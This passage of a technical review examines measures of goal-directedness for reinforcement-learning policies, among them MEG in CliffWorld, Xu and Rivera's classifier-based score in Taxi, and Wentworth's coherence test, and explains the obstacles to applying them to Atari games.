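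MEG can also rise without any error when a goal is enlarged. A larger goal gives more policies a good result, but it also raises the best attainable result, and there may be fewer ways to attain the new one. For example, the mouse in the middle of the five-square corridor makes two moves and gets 1 point for each step that ends on a goal square. If squares 1 and 5 are goals, going left twice and going right twice both earn the maximum of 1 point, and an optimal policy has a MEG of 0.69. If square 4 becomes a goal as well, only going right twice earns the new maximum of 2 points, and the optimal policy has a MEG of 1.39. Something similar may happen in CliffWorld when the fourth square brings the edge of the goal region closer to the start, but confirming this would require looking at the policies.

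The other irregularity is in the first row, where the unknown-utility score is lower than the known-utility score. By definition it should be at least as high if the class of utility functions includes the environment's reward, and a network with 256 hidden units should approximate any assignment of numbers to 40 squares very closely. The search therefore missed a solution at least 3.5 better than its average result, so the score it returns is only a lower bound.

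The values in the other rows could also fall short of the maximum, and we would have no way to tell. The small margins there don't rule this out, because they only measure how much the runs differ from one another, and runs that all stop at about the same distance from the maximum will agree closely. The differences between 32.1, 33.6 and 35.4 are smaller than the known shortfall in the first row, so their order isn't reliable.

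### Random errors

In the other experiment, the goal was the corner square alone, and MacDermott and colleagues scored ε-greedy policies with ε from 0.1 to 0.9.

| ε | Known-utility MEG | Unknown-utility MEG |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 26.1 ± 0.11 |
| 0.2 | 1.5 | 17.4 ± 0.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 11.0 ± 0.25 |
| 0.4 | 0.50 | 6.2 ± 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 2.9 ± 0.06 |
| 0.6 | 0.04 | 1.0 ± 0.003 |
| 0.7 | 0.003 | 0.10 ± 0.002 |
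| 0.8 | 0.001 | 0.10 ± 0.003 |
| 0.9 | 0.008 | 0.091 ± 0.007 |

Both scores fall towards 0 as the moves become more random. MacDermott and colleagues call the first decline predictable, since the policies become less optimal for the environment's reward. The second score falls because a nearly uniform random policy doesn't look goal-directed towards any utility function over states.

Some of the decline is unavoidable because no observer can predict random moves. Assuming ordinary ε-greedy policies, a policy with ε = 0.1 makes its preferred move 92.5% of the time. An observer who knew this exact rule would gain 1.04 nats per step over random guessing, compared with 1.39 for a policy that always makes its preferred move. That is about a quarter less, and the unknown-utility score falls by a similar fraction, from 34.3 for the optimal policy to 26.1. At this noise level, the best utility function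 found therefore predicts the policy nearly as well as the exact rule does.

At the higher noise level of ε = 0.5, the walker still makes its preferred move 62.5% of the time. An observer who knew the rule would keep roughly a fifth of the noise-free score, but the unknown-utility score falls to about a twelfth. The search may have fallen short again, but part of the gap probably arises because MEG assumes a particular kind of mistake.

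### Why the kind of error matters

The known-utility score is 37.8 for the optimal policy and 2.4 at ε = 0.1. Making one move in ten at random seems to remove 94% of the evidence that the walker is pursuing the goal. The paper doesn't explain this drop. It may occur because the policies make different errors from those the model predicts. A soft-optimal policy makes mistakes that lose little utility often and mistakes that lose a lot rarely, whereas an ε-greedy policy makes both equally often.

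Suppose a policy makes two choices, each between a right and a wrong option, and is wrong 10% of the time on both. If both errors reduce reward by the same amount, a single value of β gives the correct error rate for both choices, and MEG is 0.74. If one error reduces reward ten times as much as the other, no single value of β gives both error rates. The best-fitting β predicts the smaller error 43% of the time and the larger one 7% of the time, and MEG drops to 0.46, even though the policy behaves the same way. A policy that never errs would score 1.39 in both cases.

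Researchers should therefore expect a lower known-utility score for a trained policy that is careless when the stakes are high. This is arguably the right result, since a walker that steps off a cliff as readily as it takes a slightly longer path is poorly described as trying to avoid the cliff. Two policies with the same rate of random errors can also have different scores because the stakes in their environments are distributed differently.

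But the mismatch is too small to explain the numbers. In the example, the score falls by a factor of 3, from 1.39 to 0.46, while in CliffWorld it falls by a factor of 16. The penalties for different errors also seem to vary less in CliffWorld than in the example. Wasting a step on the way to the goal loses the walker 11 points, because it gets −1 for that step and spends one fewer step at the goal, where it gets +10. Stepping from the goal onto the cliff and straight back loses 20.

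A rough calculation suggests that 2.4 is too low. Once a walker with ε = 0.1 has reached the goal square, it leaves on about 4% of its steps, compared with 42.5% for a random walker. A soft-optimal model must stay there about as reliably to earn the same average reward, and this alone makes it almost 0.5 nats per step better than random guessing. Five steps in the goal square would therefore account for the entire score. Each run has at least 28 steps, and reaching the goal takes roughly a dozen, so well over five remain.

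The most likely explanation may be a misplaced decimal point. Multiplying the known-utility scores for ε from 0.1 to 0.5 by ten gives 24, 15, 9.5, 5.0 and 2.0. The unknown-utility scores for the same policies are 26.1, 17.4, 11.0, 6.2 and 2.9, so each multiplied score is slightly below its counterpart, and the same is true in the remaining four rows. One would expect this pattern if the environment's reward explained the policies almost as well as the best utility function the search could find. The known-utility score would then fall from 37.8 for the optimal policy to 24 at ε = 0.1, which is unremarkable. MacDermott and colleagues have published their code, so rerunning it could settle the question. Until someone does, readers can trust the downward trend but not the size of the known-utility scores in this experiment.

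The bottom rows of the table deserve little weight. The known-utility score rises from 0.001 to 0.008 between ε = 0.8 and ε = 0.9, and the unknown-utility score barely changes after ε = 0.7, although the policies keep getting closer to random. Differences this small may reflect only where the search for β or for the network's weights stopped.

A more important limitation for trained policies is that the experiment varies only one kind of incompetence. An ε-greedy policy picks the best move in every square, except when it moves at random. Neither experiment includes the errors a learned policy might make, such as keeping to the bottom row out of excessive caution or failing only in a few squares it rarely saw in training.

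### Scores depend on where the policy goes

MEG averages over the situations a policy encounters when it runs, so in CliffWorld the score mostly describes the goal and a narrow band of squares leading to it. If the optimal policy's moves were replaced with random ones in every square it never reaches, the score would stay the same, even though the altered policy would perform very poorly if started in one of those squares.

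Conversely, two policies that differ only in their first move can have very different scores. Imagine a mouse that first chooses between two doors and then makes nine more moves, each between two options. Behind the right-hand door, it always makes the only move that brings it closer to the cheese. Behind the left-hand door, it moves at random. If its policy is to go right at the start, all ten moves are predictable and it can score 6.93. If its policy is to go left, only the first move is predictable, and no utility function can give it more than 0.69. With 99 moves after the doors, the first policy would score up to a hundred times as much as the second.

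MacDermott and colleagues call this dependence on the distribution of situations the primary drawback of MEG. In a small world, a simple partial remedy is to start the policy in many different squares, or move the goal, and recompute the score each time. But all the CliffWorld scores come from policies that start in the top left corner.

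## Comparing a policy with policies trained on random rewards

MEG does not depend on what a policy would do in squares it never reaches. Dylan Xu's measure does, because it treats a deterministic policy as a table with one action for every state. Xu asks whether the table is more likely to have been produced by drawing a reward function at random and finding a policy that does well on it, or by filling in every entry at random.

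Xu developed the measure in early 2024 during a fellowship, mentored by the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo. Xu, writing as dx26 (2024), introduced it in *Measuring Coherence of Policies in Toy Environments* for very small MDPs, where a solver can find the best policy exactly. A second forum post applied it to policies produced by a learning algorithm. Juan-Pablo Rivera then joined Xu for the paper, and they changed several settings of the second experiment and added another experiment on the language model Llama-2.

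### Trying without succeeding

In the essay *Focus* (2020), Adam Shimi had already proposed comparing a policy with policies produced by reinforcement learning. Shimi wanted to separate having a goal from being good at reaching it. For example, AlphaGo would consistently lose to its stronger successor AlphaZero, but it seems just as directed towards winning when it loses.

To compute a policy's focus on a goal, a researcher first assigns a reward of 1 to the goal states and 0 to all others. The researcher then collects the policies that reinforcement learning produces for this reward, including those from the middle of training, and measures how far the original policy is from this collection, for example by counting the states in which it chooses a different action. A smaller distance means a higher focus. A clumsy policy can therefore have a high focus if it resembles a partly trained one.

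Deciding which policies belong in the collection is hard. Training can start from any policy, so if it may stop before the first update, every policy is in the collection and has maximal focus. Shimi suggested requiring enough training to update the value of every state at least once, but conceded in the comments that this limits the measure to policies whose training has, in a sense, covered everything.

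Goals also need to be weighted, because if every state is a goal state, all policies are optimal and have maximal focus. Shimi wanted to discount such trivial goals but had no formula for doing so. One commenter described a long row of states in which each action either moves the agent forward one state or returns it to the start. The best policies for reaching state 50 and state 51 differ in a single state, so each has almost maximal focus on the other's goal.

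Xu's measure doesn't require the researcher to name a goal. It draws many reward functions at random and replaces the distance with a probability.

### Four ways to draw a policy

Xu uses four methods of generating policies.

| Method | Procedure |
|---|---|
| Uniform policy sampling (UPS) | Choose an action at random in every state |
| Uniform reward sampling (URS) | Draw a reward between −1 and 1 for every transition, then find an optimal policy |
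| Uniform sparsity sampling (USS) | Draw rewards for only some transitions, leave the rest at or near 0, then find an optimal policy |
| UUS | Draw rewards only for terminal states, where an episode ends, then find an optimal policy |

The goal-directedness score of a policy π compares two of these methods. For URS and UPS it is

G(π) = P(π | URS) / P(π | UPS)

The denominator is easy to compute because UPS gives every deterministic policy the same probability. With 10 states and 4 actions, there are 4¹⁰ such policies, about a million. The numerator is hard to estimate directly because any particular policy is optimal for very few reward functions. One would have to solve the MDP for millions of random rewards to find a given policy even a few times.

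Xu therefore estimates the ratio indirectly. Suppose someone flips a fair coin and draws a policy by URS if it lands heads and by UPS if it lands tails. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a policy π came from URS is

p = ½ P(π | URS) / [ ½ P(π | URS) + ½ P(π | UPS) ]

The halves cancel. The probability that it came from UPS, 1 − p, has the same denominator but P(π | UPS) on top, so dividing one by the other gives

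p / (1 − p) = P(π | URS) / P(π | UPS) = G(π)

A researcher can generate as many labelled examples of both kinds as needed and train a binary classifier to estimate p. If the classifier gives a policy p = 0.8, its score is 0.8/0.2 = 4, so URS is four times as likely as UPS to produce it. A score of 1 means both are equally likely to produce it. The calculation resembles the comparison of agent and device mixtures, but uses a classifier instead of the two formulas.

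When the two kinds of policy are easy to tell apart, a small error in p changes the ratio a lot. Raising p from 0.98 to 0.99 raises the ratio from 49 to 99, and few classifiers are accurate enough to make that difference meaningful. Xu and Rivera suggest splitting the comparison into smaller steps, since the ratio of USS to UPS equals the ratio of USS to URS times the ratio of URS to UPS. Each step compares methods that are more alike, so the probabilities should stay further from 0 and 1.

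### A mouse with two squares

The score can be calculated exactly in a small enough world. Suppose a mouse lives in two squares and can stay or move at each step. URS draws four rewards, one for staying in each square and one for each move between them. If the discount factor is close to 1, only the long-run average reward matters, so the best plan is to stay in square 1, stay in square 2 or alternate between them, whichever gives the highest average.

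| Policy | UPS | URS | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to square 1 and stay there | 0.25 | 0.354 | 1.42 |
| Go to square 2 and stay there | 0.25 | 0.354 | 1.42 |
| Always move | 0.25 | 0.292 | 1.17 |
| Always stay | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

The policy that always stays scores 0 because, whichever square gives more reward for staying, a mouse in the other square should go there. Always moving is optimal slightly less often than going to one square and staying there, because its reward is the average of two random rewards, which is less often extreme than a single one.

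Even the best possible classifier would label only 62.5% of policies correctly here. It would label the first three policies in the table "URS" and so mislabel three quarters of the random ones. Low accuracy can therefore mean that the two methods produce similar policies rather than that the classifier is bad.

The scores also depend on the discount factor and on what the rewards are for. With a discount factor of 0, the best action in each square depends only on the immediate rewards, so all four policies are equally likely under URS and all score 1. If the rewards are for being in a square instead of for making a move, going back and forth can never beat staying in the better square, so always moving scores 0 and the first two policies score 2.

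### Sparse rewards as simple goals

A reward function made of forty unrelated numbers, one for each transition in a world of 10 states and 4 actions, isn't much like a goal, and it leaves room for trivial fits. URS reduces this problem by measuring how many reward functions a policy is optimal for, rather than whether one exists, but Xu and Rivera also want to give more weight to simple rewards. They use sparsity as a proxy for simplicity, because a reward on only a few transitions takes fewer numbers to specify. They also expect policies for sparse rewards to be far-sighted, because these policies have to cross many unrewarded states to reach a reward.

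Other definitions of simplicity are much harder to compute than a count of rewarded transitions. Xu and Rivera compare their score with one by Vanessa Kosoy, which uses the length of the shortest program that specifies a utility function and takes a maximum over all utility functions and all universal machines. The count is cruder, though. "Stay in the left half of the map" is a simple goal, but the count treats it as complex because it rewards half of the states.

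A sparse reward doesn't always constrain the policy much either. Xu and Rivera draw rewards between −1 and 1, so about half of them are penalties. If the only nonzero reward is a penalty on one transition, any policy that avoids that transition is optimal, whatever it does elsewhere. The solver then has to choose among many tied actions. If it always picks the first one on its list, a classifier could learn to recognise that pattern and would appear to have learned something about goals.

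In their experiment with learned policies, Xu and Rivera gave the supposedly unrewarded states tiny random rewards to break such ties. (The paper prints the range as 10⁻⁹ to 10⁹, which would make these rewards enormous. It presumably should be −10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁹.)

### Random MDPs

The first experiment used 10,000 randomly generated MDPs with 10 states, 4 actions and a discount factor of 0.9. Transitions were deterministic, and every state had at least one self-loop, an action that leaves the state unchanged. For each MDP, Xu drew a number k between 1 and the number of transitions and assigned random rewards to k of them. A solver found an optimal policy for half of the MDPs, and the other half got random policies. The classifiers had to distinguish the optimal policies from the random ones without access to the rewards.

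Xu tried a logistic regression and a neural network with three layers of 64 units, and gave them several kinds of information:

- the raw policy table, with the map of transitions and the discount factor;
- how many steps the policy takes to enter a loop from each starting state, and how long the loop is;
- the number of states directly reachable from those the policy visits ("out-arrows"), and whether the policy takes a self-loop.

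Self-loops were the most predictive feature, followed by out-arrows and then the distance to a loop. Optimal policies had fewer self-loops and more out-arrows. Combining features raised accuracy by only about 1 to 4 percentage points, and the neural network did not do significantly better than logistic regression.

The result for self-loops fits the example of the mouse with two squares. A random policy stays put in about a quarter of the states, or 2.5 out of 10. If every state is reachable from every other, an optimal policy with a discount factor very close to 1 stays put in at most one state, because from all the others it heads for the loop with the highest average reward. A discount factor of 0.9 weakens this contrast but shouldn't remove it.

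Xu and Rivera connect the finding with power-seeking. Alexander Turner and colleagues argued that in MDPs with certain symmetries, optimal policies for most rewards tend to keep their options open, and a policy that stays in one state forever gives up its options. Xu and Rivera chose the features with this theory in mind, and the results are consistent with it. This is evidence about optimal policies in worlds with self-loops, but it doesn't show that the score measures what people mean by goal-directedness, because a policy that avoids self-loops may only be collecting forty arbitrary rewards efficiently.

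The same features failed to distinguish USS from URS. Xu found this a little surprising, since the classifiers could tell each of them from UPS. However, the scores against UPS were nearly the same for both methods. If two ratios with the same denominator are equal, dividing one by the other gives 1 for every policy, so a classifier has nothing to learn. The way k is drawn may explain the similarity. If k is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 40, about half of the transitions have a reward on average, so the rewards are not very sparse.

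The approach also worked poorly in MDPs where each action could lead to many different states. Xu drew the transition probabilities for one such MDP at random and solved it for 10,000 random reward functions. The optimal policies looked almost uniformly distributed, with the most common one appearing only 1 to 3 times, and sparser rewards didn't change this. One likely reason is that the choice of action has little effect on later rewards when every action can lead to many states, so the best action is mostly the one with the highest immediate reward. All policies would then score about 1, as in the two-square world with a discount factor of 0.

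Counting repeats is a weak check, though, because it could miss a distribution that is far from uniform. If these MDPs also had 10 states and 4 actions, 10,000 uniform draws from a million policies would produce about 48 repeated pairs and probably no policy three times. Even if only a quarter of the policies were ever optimal, the most common one would appear only about three times.

### Learned policies in Taxi

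Xu next scored policies produced by a learning algorithm. The experiment used Taxi-v3, a small game from OpenAI's Gym library in which a taxi must pick up a passenger and drop them off at the right place. The game has 500 states, one for each combination of the taxi's position, the passenger's location and the destination. The taxi has six actions, which are four moves, picking up and dropping off. The game's own reward is +20 for a delivery, −10 for an illegal pick-up or drop-off and −1 for any other step.

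Xu used Q-learning to train 50 tables of action values (Q-tables) on rewards from UUS and 50 on rewards from URS, for 1,000 episodes each. Each table defined a policy that takes the highest-valued action in each state, giving 100 policies with known labels.

Xu left UPS out of the comparison because telling a trained policy from a random one had proved very easy, and because a classifier could do it by recognising traces of the training process unrelated to goals. Both sets in the new comparison came from Q-learning with the same number of episodes. Xu also withheld the Q-table values from the classifier, because they tended to be much smaller for UUS and might have revealed the label.

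Xu trained a small, fully connected network and a graph neural network, which passes information between states that are one action apart. Both reached a test loss below 0.2 with the right settings and enough attempts, although the graph network did so in only about one run in eight. Assuming the usual log loss, giving both labels a probability of 0.5 would produce a loss of 0.69, and a loss of 0.2 corresponds to a probability of about 0.82 for the correct label.

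This shows that policies for sparse and dense rewards differ in a way that a network can detect. To find out whether the difference had anything to do with goal-directedness, Xu scored three further sets of policies:

1. Policies trained for 20,000 episodes on Taxi's own reward, which performed almost optimally.
2. Policies from Monte Carlo tree search, a method that looks ahead by simulating many sequences of actions, guided here by the Q-tables from the first set.
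3. Copies of the first set with 70 to 80 of the 500 actions changed so that the taxi got stuck in loops.

Xu expected high scores for the first two and a lower score for the third, and reported in the forum post that the classifiers' scores matched these expectations.

### The damaged policies again

In the paper, by contrast, the damaged policies received roughly the same ratings as the intact ones. Xu and Rivera had changed the comparison to USS against URS, trained for 10,000 episodes instead of 1,000, and attached the rewards to states. They used an ensemble of 40 graph networks. URS gave a reward to all 500 states, and USS to 5 of them (1%).

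Xu and Rivera then swapped actions 0 and 1, 2 and 3, and 4 and 5 throughout each policy. In Taxi, this exchanges south with north, east with west, and picking up with dropping off. The ratings still didn't change, even though a taxi that used to drive to its passenger now drove away.

Picking up and dropping off usually leave the taxi where it is, so the swap preserves the set of states in which the policy keeps the taxi in place. Xu and Rivera conclude that the classifiers were measuring something like this set, and treat the result as evidence against the classifiers generalising well. A measure of goal-directedness could reasonably give a clumsy taxi the same score as a skilled one, as Shimi wanted. But a taxi with every direction reversed is pursuing either a different goal or none, and its moves would probably fit together less well near walls and at the passenger's location.

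Another test by Xu and Rivera supports the same conclusion. In the trained Taxi policies, they replaced each action that left the taxi in place, with probability one half, with an action that moved it. Policies for state-based rewards should tend to remain in good states, so the researchers expected this change to make the policies look less goal-directed. Instead, the classifier comparing URS with UPS rated the altered policies even more strongly as URS than the originals. It gave the tree-search policies a lower rating than the Q-learning policies that had guided the search, though both ratings were on the same side of the scale.

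The two versions of the experiment also gave different results for ordinary Taxi agents. Agents trained on Taxi's own reward looked more like products of sparse rewards in the forum version, but in the paper they looked like products of dense ones. Xu and Rivera suggest that this is because a taxi can collect the large reward for a delivery only once, while a policy for random state rewards can circle through a good state repeatedly. Changing the sparsity setting moved all the policies' ratings considerably towards the sparse end. Anyone using the score would have to fix such settings in advance, with no obvious principle for choosing them.

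### Longer training and continuous states

In the forum version, agents trained for fewer than about 10,000 episodes resembled sparse-reward policies. The ratings fell for agents trained longer, although more training should make an agent better at Taxi. Xu's interpretation was that the classifier doesn't extend to agents trained for much longer than its own examples, which were trained for 1,000 episodes each. If so, classifying a policy may require about as much computation as producing it, because the researcher must train the comparison policies for a similar length of time. This takes little computation in Taxi, where all the experiments run on a laptop in about three hours, but it would take a prohibitive amount for a large model.

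The decline didn't recur in the paper, where the ratings stayed close to 0, the URS end of the scale, whether the agents had trained for a few dozen episodes or many thousands. Xu and Rivera see this as encouraging because it suggests that a classifier trained on policies that take little compute to train could score policies that take much more. A less favourable explanation is that the rating may not depend on the policy's goal, since it is the same for a novice policy, an expert policy and an expert policy with its directions reversed.

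A different limit appeared in CartPole, a game in which a cart has to keep a pole balanced. The game's states consist of continuous quantities such as the pole's angle, so a policy practically never returns to exactly the same state. If every new state gets its own random reward, a reward function meant to be sparse amounts to noise at every step, and Xu could not distinguish it from a dense one. The natural remedy would be to divide the range of states into a finite number of cells, but Xu didn't implement this, and the cell size would be another setting that affects the score.

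### Goals or traces of training

The method's central weakness is that nobody knows how goal-directed the policies it scores really are. A low test loss shows that a classifier can identify which reward process produced a policy, but not that the difference it detects is goal-directedness, because the labels record only how Xu generated each policy. The evidence that the score measures goal-directedness is that the ratings agree with intuition on a few test sets, but the score was supposed to improve on intuition.

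Xu and Rivera acknowledge the problem and advise against giving much weight to either success or failure on these tests. Their response to the damaged policies shows how hard the problem is to avoid. When the ratings did not drop, they considered that the classifiers might be wrong, but also that their definition of incoherence, which they had used to damage the policies, might be. They had no independent standard for deciding between the two explanations.

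The classifiers could also have detected differences in how well the policies were trained. Xu gave both groups the same number of episodes but didn't check that they had learned their rewards equally well. Q-learning may take much longer to find rewards when only a few states have them, so the policies labelled "sparse" could also have been less trained. Xu later suggested that matching policies by their performance on their own rewards might have been better.

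This problem especially affects the comparison of URS with UPS. For one of the tests, Xu and Rivera trained the Taxi agents for only ten episodes, to avoid extreme probabilities, and the classifier still rated them strongly as URS. With Gym's default limit of 200 steps per episode, ten episodes provide at most 2,000 updates for a table with 3,000 entries, so at least a third of the entries still had their starting values. Such an agent can hardly have learned to deliver passengers, but, like the URS policies, it came from Q-learning.

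Xu and Rivera used tree search to produce some of the policies in both groups of the training data, so that the classifiers would not be trained only on policies from Q-learning. But they kept only classifiers with a test loss below 0.6, which is not far below the 0.69 expected from giving both groups equal probability. Choosing classifiers by their test loss makes that loss an optimistic estimate of their loss on new policies, particularly with a dataset of only about a hundred policies.

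Xu and Rivera could have run a cleaner control. The paper describes Taxi as too complex for exact methods, but dynamic programming can easily handle 500 states and 6 actions. They could have computed exactly optimal policies for new random rewards, then tested the classifiers trained on Q-learning policies on these optimal policies. If the classifiers still distinguished sparse from dense rewards, they would have learned something about the rewards. If they failed, the difference they had learned would probably be a by-product of Q-learning.

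### A consistency test without a classifier

In the comments on the first post, John Wentworth proposed testing a policy for consistency directly. He developed the idea in *Coherence of Caches and Agents* (2024). Suppose a system cares only about the state it ends up in at some much later time. The value of being in a state now is then the value of the best state it can reach in the next step:

V_t(s) = max over actions a of V_(t+1)(next state after a)

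This is the Bellman equation, the basic equation of dynamic programming, without a term for immediate reward. Wentworth asks whether states can be given values that satisfy this equation and make the policy's choice always the best one. Giving every state the same value always works, so that solution doesn't count.

Some policies fail because their choices are circular. Suppose a policy chooses a cookie over pizza, pizza over a carrot and a carrot over a cookie. Each food would have to be worth at least as much as the one it was chosen over, so all three must be worth the same. If circles like this link all the outcomes, every outcome must have the same value and the policy isn't pursuing any of them.

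A coauthor of the post objected that a value function consistent with the policy always exists. Wentworth replied that this is true only if the equation includes a payoff at every step, and that his test removes this payoff to exclude trivial fits. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024) proves the general result for deterministic worlds, where a policy fails exactly when its choices contradict each other in a way that links all final states.

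Wentworth's test and Xu's score can disagree. In the two-square world, the mouse that always stays fails the test and scores 0. The mouse that always moves also fails, because it prefers whichever square it is not in, but it scores 1.17 under URS. URS allows rewards for the moves themselves, while Wentworth deliberately leaves them out. A guard who walks back and forth all night would fail Wentworth's test if the model contained only the guard's position, even though walking the route may be the guard's goal. A commenter on Wentworth's essay made a similar objection, with the example of a man who wants to get out of debt but also wants to act honourably along the way.

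A pass-or-fail result is also coarse. In Taxi, the destination stays the same for a whole episode, so no action can change a value that depends only on the destination. Such values make every policy optimal even when they aren't all equal, so even the damaged taxis technically pass. A useful version of the test would have to count contradictions among the states a policy can choose between.

One of the first post's authors sketched such a version in the comments. It gives rewards only to terminal states and checks whether the policy takes the shortest path to the one it reaches, whether it trades off distance against destination in the same way from every starting point, and whether these choices imply a ranking of the destinations. The score would allow for some contradictions, but nobody in the discussion computed it. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* offers another way to make the measure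 a matter of degree. It lets a policy fall slightly short of the best value, so a contradiction implies that two outcomes are nearly equal in value instead of exactly equal.

Xu and Rivera tested the equation on a Q-table during training. Every 400 episodes, they measured the average gap between the value of an action and the discounted value of the best action in the next state. If the table came to represent a purely long-term goal, the gap should shrink. It grew instead, and they concluded that the assumption of no immediate payoff is very strong.

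Successful learning should produce this growth in Taxi. The gap starts at zero because the Q-table is initialized with zeros. In a correct Q-table, the gap equals the immediate reward, which is 1 in size for a move and 10 for most attempts to pick up or drop off, or about 4 on average over the six actions. The measurement therefore reflects Taxi's penalty for every step and gives little evidence about whether the agent's choices are consistent.

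The test also depends on the structure of the environment. A commenter pointed out that if only one route leads to each state, as in a branching tree, no two choices can contradict each other, so every policy passes. A language model that extends a text one token at a time moves through such a tree, so every language model is coherent by this standard.

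## What stands in the way on Atari

Atari 2600 video games are a standard test for reinforcement learning. In Pong, a neural network takes the screen image as input, moves a paddle and learns from the points it wins and loses. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a score from any of the measures above for an Atari policy. Taxi, with its 500 states, is probably the closest anyone has come. MacDermott and colleagues thought neural networks might allow MEG to scale up, but warned that computing it "may well be computationally intractable in high dimensional settings".

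### Too many states to sweep

Computing MEG exactly means finding a soft value for every action in every state at every step, and doing it again whenever β or the utility function changes. CliffWorld has 40 states and 4 actions, so if runs last 40 steps, one pass takes 40 × 4 × 40 = 6,400 values, which a laptop can compute easily. The Atari console has 128 bytes of working memory, or 1,024 bits, so its memory alone has 2¹⁰²⁴ possible configurations, a number with 309 digits. Most of these never occur in play, but nobody can list the ones that do.

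Atari policies usually take the screen as input instead of the console's memory. The standard input is four successive screens, each shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels, which makes 84 × 84 × 4 = 28,224 numbers (Tucker, Gleave and Russell, 2018, *Inverse reinforcement learning for video games*). The input for controlling a simulated humanoid robot, one of the harder control tasks of the time, had 376 numbers.

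The four screens also create a problem that faster computers won't solve. Successive screens show which way the paddle has just moved, so a utility network that takes them as input can reward the moves the policy makes. This allows the same trivial fits as pairs of successive squares did in the corridor, and a deterministic Atari policy might score close to the maximum whatever it did. To prevent this, the researcher would have to restrict the utility function to a few variables, such as the points or the position of the ball, and would need some idea of the policy's goal to choose them.

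A related measure, from *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty* (2023), has the same difficulty with neural networks. It scores how far a policy seems to intend an outcome, which involves computing the highest and lowest probabilities of that outcome under any policy. The method requires a policy in an MDP, so applying it to a neural network would first require an efficient way to translate the network into such a policy, at least for the relevant part of the state space.

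### Estimating MEG by playing

If the utility is simply the game's points, one can avoid the sweep through all states. Atari games are deterministic unless the researcher adds randomness, so the same moves always earn the same points. A soft-optimal policy then gives each sequence of moves a probability proportional to exp(β × points). If all games last equally many moves, the definition of MEG reduces to

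MEG_U(π) = max over β of [ β × J(π) − ln E_random( exp(β × points) ) ]

where J(π) is the policy's average number of points and E_random is the average over games played with random moves. The corridor mouse that gets the cheese half the time has J = 0.5, and random moves get the cheese one time in four. With β = ln 3, the formula gives 0.55 − ln(¾ × 1 + ¼ × 3) = 0.14, as before.

A researcher can estimate both averages from sampled games, but random play rarely scores well. In the racing game Enduro, Tucker and colleagues report 0 points for a random policy and over 400 for their trained expert. If every random game in the sample scores 0, the second term is 0 for any β. The estimate is then at least 400β, which grows without limit as β increases.

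The estimate is finite only if the sample contains a random game at least as good as the policy's average. The probability of such a game is at most e^(−MEG), so more goal-directed policies tend to require more random games. If an Atari policy had a MEG of 37.8, like the optimal policy in CliffWorld, it would take at least 26 quadrillion random games on average to get one that good.

A more practical approach is to train a neural network to estimate the soft values, as researchers do in maximum entropy reinforcement learning. The network needs to be accurate only on screens that appear in play. However, its estimates become outdated whenever β or the utility function changes, so the researcher has to retrain it at each gradient step or accept some error.

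The score can then be too high, so it is no longer a guaranteed lower bound. For example, the mouse that always gets the cheese on the right and gets it 60% of the time on the left has a MEG for cheese of 0.19, because the true soft-optimal model assigns an 80% probability to getting the cheese on either side. A poorly trained network with the same weakness on the left would predict the mouse better and give a score of 0.36. This is a realistic worry on Atari, because the network that estimates the soft values may well have the same architecture as the policy and do badly on the same screens.

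A researcher could also score each move separately. An emulator, the program that imitates the console, can save and restore a game, so the researcher could stop at a given moment, try every possible move, let the policy play on after each one and compare the points. With six possible moves and ten continuations for each, scoring 1,000 moments takes 60,000 continuations. At 300 moves each, that is 18 million moves, which is feasible to run.

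The result would be a different quantity from MEG, because the policy's own later play becomes part of the environment. It would show whether each move helps the score given how the policy will go on playing, but would reveal little about whether the moves form a good plan. The differences between moves would also often be tiny, since a good player recovers from almost any single wrong move.

### A solved game for every goal

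The agent mixture of Orseau and colleagues takes little compute once each goal's MDP is solved. Solving the MDPs takes almost no time in the balloon maze, but on Atari it would take nearly all the compute, because the researcher would have to train a policy for each goal on the list, with no guarantee that it would play close to optimally.

The agent mixture requires knowing exactly which moves tie for best, but even a well-trained network gives only approximate values. Suppose a Pong policy has six moves to choose from. On 900 of 1,000 steps, the ball is so far away that all six are equally good, and the policy picks among them arbitrarily. On each of the other 100 steps, only one move is good, and the policy makes it. With exact values, the hypothesis that the policy's goal is to win predicts these moves better than random guessing by 172 nats.

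A network will almost never give six moves exactly equal values, so one of them will have the highest value. The policy will match that choice on about 150 of the 900 unimportant steps and appear to err on the other 750. The advantage over random guessing falls to 19 nats, even though the network is right about every move that matters. Treating nearly equal values as ties would fix this example, but the score would then depend on the threshold the researcher chose.

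The device mixture needs a new list of contexts for Atari. The maze had 24, and the triangle kept returning to them. If every Atari screen were a separate context, hardly any would recur, and the formula would give each move the same probability as random guessing. Any policy that could be predicted a little better than chance by assuming some goal would then count as an agent.

Orseau and colleagues mention decision trees and neural networks as other possible models of devices, and these would recognise similar screens. But a network as large as the policy could learn to imitate it, including its mistakes. This would favour classifying the policy as a device, just as a mixture over all programs would.

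### Hundreds of training runs

The intervention algorithm of Kenton and colleagues requires fresh data for every altered mechanism and, on one reading, a newly trained policy. If a researcher picks six features of Pong, such as ball speed and paddle length, and tries every combination of two settings for each, there are 64 versions of the game. Five training runs per version, to tell adaptation from random variation, make 320 runs, and Tucker and colleagues note that learning a good policy takes millions of frames. The researcher also needs a way to alter the game, either by rewriting its program or by overwriting the console's memory during play.

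Testing fewer versions saves computation, but the algorithm may miss an arrow that an untested version would have revealed. A missing arrow can change which variables the algorithm labels as decisions and utilities.

Training the classifier also requires many policies. Xu estimates that classifying a policy takes about as much computation as training it, but this seems optimistic for a new game, because the training set in Taxi contained 100 policies. If each of them needs as much training as the policy being scored, producing the set takes 100 times as much computation as the original training run, though the researcher can reuse the classifier for other policies in the same game. Training the policies only briefly would take less computation, but it is unclear from the Taxi results whether such policies would be enough.

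It is also unclear how to define a random reward on Atari. A game rarely returns to exactly the same state, so a separate random number for each state would amount to noise, as in CartPole. Xu and Rivera suggest that future work define rewards over human concepts. In Breakout, where the player knocks out bricks with a ball, one could draw random weights for hitting a brick, losing a life or moving to the left side of the screen.

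A network could learn to pursue such rewards. The score would then compare the policy only with policies for goals built from the researcher's list of events, and a policy with a goal outside the list might look no more goal-directed than a random one. The researcher would also have to find another input for the classifier, because nobody can write out an Atari policy as a table with one entry per state. The classifier could perhaps use the policy's moves on a fixed sample of screens, but the choice of sample would then affect the score. Xu and Rivera say that their metric becomes more approximate as the experiments get more complex.

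### Inferring rewards from Atari play

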